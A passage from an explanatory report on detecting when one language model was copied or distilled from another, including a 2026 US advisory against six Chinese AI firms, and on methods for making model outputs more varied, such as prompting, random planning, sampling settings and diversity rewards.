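P and Q are the two models' answer distributions for one prompt, and M is their average. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always picks 42 and the other picks 42 and 37 equally often, the result is about 0.31.

Bruckner designed the test to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. The median distance between two halves of the same model's answers was 0.140, compared with 0.463 between answers from different models. At the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, the test rejected 7.3% of true matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. That is accurate enough to check a single claim, but comparing all 13,530 pairs among 165 models would produce nearly 1,000 false matches.

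For 59.5% of models, the model with the closest fingerprint belonged to the same documented family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 from an open Qwen model, a distance typical of two samples from one model. Bruckner treats this as an anomaly and does not accuse Writer of copying. Fingerprints can miss a known link. A model that Nvidia built from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, which Bruckner attributes to heavy post-training. Training on Qwen's outputs could have the same effect, though the study did not test this.

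Other fingerprinting methods require more access to the models. *TokenPrint* (2026) uses a model's internal states, so it can't be applied to most commercial systems. *Stemma* (2026) requires token probabilities from the suspected source but only text from the suspected copy, so it mainly suits a company checking for models derived from its own.

### Finding a teacher

Most of these tests look for a model that descends from another model's weights. Distillation is harder to detect, because a student may adopt only part of its teacher's behaviour. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that direct similarity is an unreliable guide, and compared the student with an earlier version of itself or another close relative instead. For a teacher's answer y, the score is

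gain = L_reference(y) − L_student(y)

where L is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens. Suppose teacher A's answers have a loss of 0.50 under the student and 0.55 under the reference, while teacher B's have 0.80 and 1.10. The student predicts A's answers better, but perhaps only because they are simple. The gain is 0.05 for A and 0.30 for B, which points to B as the teacher.

Rawat and colleagues tried this on 19 students that they had trained themselves, choosing among four possible teachers for each. The percentages show how often each method named the right one:

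| Method | Llama 3.3 70B was the teacher | Qwen3 8B was the teacher | GPT-OSS 120B was the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Similarity of embeddings | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Student's loss alone | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Gain over the reference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Embedding similarity worked perfectly for one teacher and was worse than guessing for the others, so a few successes with it prove little. The perfect scores for the gain come from a simple case where each student had one teacher, used only in the last stage of training, and that teacher was among the candidates. To decide whether any candidate was the teacher, Rawat and colleagues also require the top-scoring candidate to lead by a clear margin on two separate sets of prompts. The method needs the suspect's token probabilities for text that someone else wrote, which many commercial services don't provide.

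Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some small models on a teacher model's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. The test caught every distilled suspect at a false-alarm level of 2%, but the study was preliminary, with one teacher and one type of student. Applying the test to a large commercial model would require training many comparison models.

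A company can also watermark its model in advance, which means slightly biasing its word choices according to a secret key. A model trained on its answers may learn the same bias. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this approach on models that had not learned from the watermarked model and found that the false alarm rate matched the chosen threshold. But a watermark can't reveal copying from answers that a competitor collected before the company introduced it, and Rawat and colleagues cite research showing that later training can weaken or remove the signal.

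### Shared favourites, odd characters and borrowed names

Someone with only a few similar outputs can't run most of these tests, and relying on style instead can mislead them, as Parikh's results show. A simple test of shared answers that gave more weight to rare ones flagged 259 of the 5,460 pairs of models. But some models give the most common answer less often than others, and some give rarer answers when they depart from it. Two models with the same tendencies will share more rare answers even if they are unrelated. After Parikh corrected for both tendencies, no pairs were flagged.

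That result doesn't rule out links, because 96 one-word questions provide little evidence about any single pair. The pooled results did show family resemblance. The closest match was a relative for 56 of 93 models, compared with about 43 expected from the general tendencies alone. That excess is too small to identify the source of a particular model.

If almost every model has the same favourite answer, two models are about as likely to share it whether or not one was copied from the other, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Longer answers have the same problem. *Artificial Hivemind* reports high similarity between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, but this can't establish distillation because the study didn't compare them with pairs of models known to be unrelated.

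Rare habits are more useful than common ones for detecting copying. Rawat and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models used unusual Unicode characters where most text has plain ones, and that student models trained on their outputs kept the habit. To test for it, they compared how well a student and its reference model predicted the same text with each kind of character. The habit shows where the text came from but not how it reached the student, which could have been through the web or another company's dataset.

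If a model identifies itself as another company's product, that alone does not show that it was copied. The web contains many chatbot transcripts with sentences such as "I am ChatGPT", and a model can learn to produce such sentences from them even if its developer never used ChatGPT. Instructions in the prompt can also change the name the model gives. A fair test would remove such instructions, repeat the question in many new conversations, and compare how often the model names the other product with the rate for models from the same period whose training is known.

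### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) had reported a similar White House accusation in April, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had blamed several of the same companies earlier in the year.

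The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests. It describes how they got access, including through proxy services and shared premium subscriptions. It also identifies which models were used to train which others. For example, it alleges that Moonshot used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and answers from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2.

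SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the US government's most detailed public account of the practice so far. But the advisory gives findings without data that outsiders could check. Its summary and its accounts of the DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun campaigns include no request logs or comparisons of outputs, and none of the evidence in them relies on the models giving similar answers.

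Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 and the original V3 came out. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, or the stated period may be wrong.

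Chinese officials had already defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). That defence doesn't address whether these companies used proxies to get around restrictions. The US agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate. There is more direct disagreement about how important it is. The advisory calls it the "critical core" of the companies' model development, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it to Reuters as one factor among several.

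Usage records can show that a company collected millions of answers, but not that it trained a particular model on them. A test of the finished model, such as Rawat and colleagues', could provide evidence of that training. Outsiders could try the test on R1 because DeepSeek publishes the weights, but they would need an earlier model that had not been trained on the same teacher models' outputs.

The result could still be hard to interpret. When Rawat and colleagues applied their method to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match among the candidate teachers was DeepSeek-R1. If QwQ learned from R1, and R1 had learned from an American model, QwQ could resemble the American model even if Alibaba never used it.

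## Getting more varied outputs

The easiest remedies only require changing the prompt, while changing how a model samples tokens requires access to its settings, and retraining it requires access to its weights. The right remedy also depends on the kind of variety someone wants. A dentist might want ten different drafts of a web page, or one page that doesn't look like other dentists' pages, and a remedy can help with one of these goals but not the other.

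### Making the open decisions yourself

The simplest remedy is to specify details that the model would otherwise choose by default. For example, a prompt can specify dark green, no photographs and a timeline of the first visit at the top of the page. This reduces quality little if the model follows the instructions. It makes repeated drafts more alike, but distinguishes the page from other people's if they don't make the same choices. Asking for "modern and friendly" doesn't help, because many people ask for that.

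Including details that only the user knows makes a model less likely to give the same answer it gives everyone else. Neely (2026), in *When every AI model gives the same advice*, describes how Cody Collier collected 127,918 answers to everyday questions from 65 models made by 30 companies. When asked for a book that would change the user's life, the models named *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. When asked what to study, they chose computer science 90% of the time. Giving the models specific details about the user's situation or a random number to choose with changed the answers. Neely doesn't report how much either one helped or whether the answers remained as good. An independent recount of Collier's data gave slightly different figures but the same pattern.

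Telling the models to avoid the obvious answer worked less well, because they then gave the same second answer. Anthropic describes the same effect within one model, warning that a ban on cream tends to produce another fixed palette. If two models each give one answer 90% of the time and another 8%, they match on about 82% of requests. Removing only the most common answer raises the second to 80% for both models, and they still match on about 64%. Parikh's requests for an unusual fruit mostly returned durian or rambutan, which suggests that models can also converge on the same unusual answers.

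Other changes to the wording can also fail to produce varied outputs. According to IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI*, researchers who changed their prompts for business advice got largely the same core advice from GPT-style models, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

### Drawing the choice outside the model

A random draw can replace a model's default choice without anyone having to think of a better one. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. The model first lists the decisions that will shape the answer, without making them. It then lists several distinct options for the first decision, and software picks one at random with equal probability. The model lists options for the next decision that fit the choice already made, and so on. Finally, it proposes several complete plans, the software picks one, and the model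 writes the answer.

For a dentist's page, the first decision might be what the page opens with, and a die roll could select a map of the building. The next list could then include options that only make sense with a map. Five decisions with six options each allow 7,776 (6⁵) combinations, far more than a model could usefully list at once. Someone doing this by hand can cross out unsuitable options before rolling.

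To stop bad answers from counting as variety, Geng and colleagues measured variety only among answers that scored above 95% of the average quality of ordinary answers to the same prompt. With 256 answers per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8, the procedure raised the Vendi score on everyday open-ended requests to 7.1 times that of ordinary sampling. They also removed parts of the procedure to find out which ones mattered. These are the Vendi scores for 128 answers per prompt from the same model:

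| Procedure | Everyday requests | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 10.61 | 10.08 |
| The model picks from its own lists | 5.34 | 6.75 |
| The model lists complete plans instead of single decisions | 7.61 | 8.20 |
| Each decision ignores the earlier ones | 7.96 | 8.40 |

The random choice from the model's list has to be made outside the model. When Geng and colleagues told Opus to choose at random from its own list, it favoured options near the middle, and half the variety disappeared on everyday requests. With the choice made outside the model, answers still varied when the researchers removed all randomness from three open models' token choices.

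The method's main drawback is extra computation, because each answer first needs a series of lists and plans. Geng and colleagues report that other methods need several times as many answers to reach the same variety, but this comparison counts only finished answers and leaves out the planning. The quality threshold also doesn't show how many answers fell below it.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

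Zhang and colleagues link mode collapse to raters' preference for typical text. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, needs only one change to the prompt. They ask the model for five responses, each with a probability, and tell it to sample from the full distribution. In a variant, they ask only for responses with a probability below 10%. The user or a program then picks one response.

In theory, a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to whatever the prompt requests. For a single joke, that is the most typical joke, but for a set of jokes with probabilities, it is a set that roughly reflects how common different jokes were in the training text. When Zhang and colleagues requested US states with probabilities and averaged ten trials, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities came close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

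Variety also depends on how the user picks from the set. Suppose the model gives five metaphors probabilities of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5%. Picking at random in proportion to these probabilities gives an effective number of 3.8 metaphors, while picking at random with equal probability gives 5. Always taking the first one could bring back the default.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 responses per prompt. It raised variety, measured by the distance between embeddings, to 1.6 to 2.1 times that of direct requests. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

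| Task | One answer at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The basic version lowered writing quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Two more elaborate versions avoided this in the larger models. One had the model reason first, and the other requested further sets in the same conversation.

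For jokes, the plain list produced nearly all of the gain, so the probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared lists with and without probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers, allowing up to 100 answers. With GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of them. Adding probabilities lowered the figure to 87.2%, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. With the small Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4%, 93.8% and 89.3%. Geng and colleagues also found that plain lists often did better than Verbalized Sampling. They suggest this was because they tuned the list length and collected up to 512 answers per prompt, many more than earlier studies had.

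Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the model produce several answers together, so that it can avoid repeating itself. A plain list is a reasonable first try, and probabilities are worth adding if they help with the task. But a model that starts afresh may produce much the same list again.

### Why the sampling settings do little

Temperature is the setting people most often try first, but when Janus raised it in tests, the text became nonsense before the model stopped strongly favoring its default output. Wenger and Kenett found that raising the temperature made answers to their creativity tests more varied but soon turned them into gibberish, as PsyPost reports.

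Geng and colleagues tried to prevent this by restricting the draw to the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step. These are the Vendi scores for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, again counting only answers of sufficient quality:

| Setting | Everyday requests | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 2.41 | 5.25 |
| Temperature 3, top 10 tokens | 3.28 | 3.07 |
| Temperature 5, top 20 tokens | 2.15 | 0.03 |
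| Random choices between ideas | 10.08 | 9.44 |

Any set with at least one answer has a Vendi score of 1 or more, so an average of 0.03 presumably means that almost no prompt produced an acceptable story. Small errors add up over a long text, which may be why stories suffered more than everyday answers.

Min-p sampling keeps only the tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 30%, every token with at least 3% stays. If the top token has 95%, the threshold is 9.5%, and all the other tokens are removed because they share only 5%. Min-p therefore allows variety where the model already spreads probability across several tokens, but it can't weaken a strong default.

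Jiang and colleagues found that most answers were still very similar with min-p, and concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other remedies, especially when that method may never have worked. They cite an earlier reanalysis, also led by Schaeffer, of human ratings collected by min-p's developers. In that reanalysis, min-p showed no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, variety or the balance between them.

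According to Geng and colleagues, the programming interfaces for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 don't let users change the temperature when the models' thinking mode is on. Where the setting is available, users can combine a temperature change with a better prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature improved the balance between variety and quality for Verbalized Sampling.

Chat formatting can also make outputs less varied. Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's turn from the assistant's make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperatures.

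### Expanding prompts for images

An image system can have a language model expand a short prompt into several detailed ones and draw a picture from each. This may seem to contradict the finding that longer prompts make pictures more alike. Ruan and colleagues give an equation that explains why both can be true:

H(picture | short prompt) = average H(picture | expanded prompt) + I(picture; expanded prompt)

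The first term on the right is the variety among pictures from one expansion, and the second is the variety from using different expansions. Suppose a short prompt gives 3 bits of variety on its own, and each detailed expansion of it gives only 1 bit. With 16 equally likely expansions that lead to completely different pictures, the second term is 4 bits and the total is 5. If the language model always writes the same expansion, the second term is 0 and the total is 1 bit, which is less than the short prompt gives on its own.

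In their study of prompt detail, Zhang and colleagues compared prompt expansion with other ways to add variety without retraining. Prompt expansion gave the most varied and most attractive pictures, scoring higher than real images on both measures. The language model can estimate how likely the different versions of a general request are, which the image generator cannot. For "a cat", it can suggest a black cat in one expansion and a white one in another.

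More variety than real images have isn't always better. Zhang and colleagues found that methods for adding variety can produce pictures outside the range of real ones. A set of waiting rooms that includes one under the sea is more varied than a set of real waiting rooms, but less useful to someone who needs realistic pictures. The undersea room would raise a variety score, but comparing the set with real examples of the subject would show the problem.

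Geng and colleagues used their random choices to write the expanded prompts, then generated images from them with Qwen-Image. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote the prompts, the images had a Vendi score of 9.23, compared with 4.01 for ordinary expansion. The scores included only images that matched the original prompt well enough.

Someone with access to an open image model can also vary the prompt without rewriting it. Ruan and colleagues' PromptMoG method places about 50 points at an equal distance from the prompt's embedding and draws a new embedding near one of them for each picture. On four models, it made pictures from long prompts more varied while largely preserving their match with the prompt. The points have to stay close to the original embedding, because moving them farther away risks changing the picture's subject.

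### Whether prompting is enough

Three studies seem to disagree about how much changing the prompt can increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues fixed five rewordings in advance and tested them on 12 topics and 15 models, with 50 answers for each combination. One asked for "a creative metaphor", another told the model to think of what most language models would write and choose something else, and a third gave it the role of a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised most measures of variety. The poet prompt had the largest effect, increasing the effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary) from 17.4 to 28.9 within a model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all models pooled.

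It was less clear whether the ideas became more varied. A language model sorted the answers by their main idea, and under the strongest rewordings the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance, and the share of answers the model couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers may have been original or merely confused. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality, so they don't show that the changes in output were improvements.

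Thennal D K and Hatzel tried a stronger instruction on stories. They had models take turns writing for the same prompt, gave each one all the earlier stories, and told it to write a story as different from them as possible. Each model's stories became less alike but were still usually closer to other models' stories than to people's. In a separate test on three versions of OLMo 7B, changing top-p had no consistent effect, and changing the temperature between 0.2 and 1 had a clear effect only on the version without preference training.

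Their measure records which of two stories is closer to a third. If every model's stories move apart but people's stories remain further away, the choices stay the same. The result therefore shows that the instruction didn't remove the gap between models and people, but not whether it added variety. The classifier that made the choices in these tests agreed with human judges only 77% of the time.

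Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model talk to one another for up to 1,000 rounds with no set topic. Their vocabulary kept growing, but the content soon settled and stayed fairly close to where it had started. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length moved further from their starting points.

Kong and colleagues then tested 13 remedies, including higher temperatures, different personas, changes to the models' memory, more participants, and unrelated material inserted every 30 rounds. None reliably restored variety. For the small model Phi-4, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary about 36 times as large, but the conversation's distance from its start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the tests could have missed modest gains. The distance also compares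 the average content of ten rounds with that of the first ten, so it could miss variety in a conversation that covered many subjects but kept a similar average.

| Study | Task | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | One metaphor per conversation | More spread among the answers | Yes, but no clear rise in the number of ideas |
| Thennal D K and Hatzel | Short stories | Model stories no longer closer to each other than to people's | No |
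| Kong and colleagues | Long conversations between models | Content moves further from its start, or differs more between conversations | Not reliably |

These results are compatible, since a better prompt can make separate answers more varied without making them as varied as people's work or keeping a long exchange between models from converging. The first result matters most to someone who wants a few different metaphors, and the third to someone building a system in which models feed each other ideas. The conversations also explain why choosing ideas at random may work where high temperature fails, since random choice changes the content while high temperature mostly changes the words.

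### Rewarding variety in training

Developers can make variety part of the reward used to train a model. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) includes, for comparison, a method that multiplies each answer's quality by its average distance from the other answers in its group. Suppose three equally good metaphors use a river and a fourth uses a glacier. If two rivers are 0.1 apart and a river and a glacier are 0.3 apart, each river's average distance is about 0.17 and the glacier's is 0.3. Another method, DARLING, groups answers with the same meaning and rewards each answer by the share of the other answers that differ from it. In this example, the glacier gets 1 and each river gets a third.

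Albalak and colleagues argue that because training with such rewards makes the glacier more likely, the model may learn that answer instead of learning how to find new ones. They therefore left the answering model unchanged and trained a second model to write a short text, called a primer, that guides the first towards a creative answer. The second model's reward depends on the quality and variety of the resulting answers, and on how far they are from the answering model's usual ones.

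They collected 64 answers per prompt and counted those that were good, distinct and different from the usual ones. The primers led to an average of 22.8 such answers, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for the two methods that trained the answering model directly. The comparison favours the primers somewhat, because only their reward included distance from the usual answers, which is part of the final count. The same primers also worked with four commercial models, which produced 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, with slightly higher quality. A company could therefore use a trained primer with a model it can't retrain.

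The gains from other training methods are harder to compare. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, trained models further on creative writing, then rewarded differences in genre, tone, style and names. Variety rose by more than 9% on average compared with other methods, with no loss of overall quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special tokens that represent different kinds of answer. *PRISM* (2026) also lets users control the variety, and reports that its method helped models keep exploring different solutions during later training in mathematics and programming.

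Rewarding variety can also produce nonsense. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, it was the only remedy that significantly increased the differences between conversations, but it did so because each conversation broke down and repeated different nonsense.

### Using several models

Switching between models adds variety, but with limited returns. If someone draws equally on m models, the expected similarity of two random answers is

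(1/m) × similarity within a model + (1 − 1/m) × similarity between models

In Davey and colleagues' multilingual study, average similarity was 0.857 between outputs from the same model and 0.750 between outputs from different models. At those averages, splitting outputs evenly among models would give a similarity of 0.804 with two models, 0.771 with five and 0.755 with twenty. The first few models therefore bring most of the gain, and adding more would never lower the average to the 0.657 found between different people. Switching models hardly helps where nearly all of them share a default, such as oak when asked to name a tree.

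Different models may still suit different prompts. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* proposes a router, a program that learns which model to use for each prompt. Mixing model families in one conversation is less promising, because it was one of the remedies that failed in Kong and colleagues' tests.

### Testing a remedy before relying on it

A fair test compares the old and new methods on the same prompts, with the same number of answers and similar length limits. If the new method produces lists, the tester should take one random answer from each list, because answers within a list avoid one another. People who don't know which method produced an answer should judge its quality, using a standard set in advance. Only then does it make sense to count ideas, and only among the acceptable answers. A made-up result might look like this:

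| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | 50 | 50 |
| Acceptable answers | 48 | 36 |
| Share of the most common idea among them | 79% | 33% |
| Different ideas among them | 4 | 11 |

The new prompt gives nearly three times as many usable ideas, but more than a quarter of its answers are unacceptable. That suits someone who will read all 50 answers and choose one, but not a service that sends the first answer straight to a customer. The comparison should also include how much computing each method uses, especially for methods that plan each answer first.

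Fifty answers are enough to detect only large changes. If the most common idea falls from 80% to 60% of answers, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points. Judges may also prefer typical answers, as raters of chatbot answers seem to, so it helps to ask them whether an answer meets the brief instead of how much they like it.

Someone who wants output that differs from other people's also needs to run the new prompt on several companies' models. If most of them give the same new answer, such as comparing time to a glacier, the prompt has only replaced one shared default with another.
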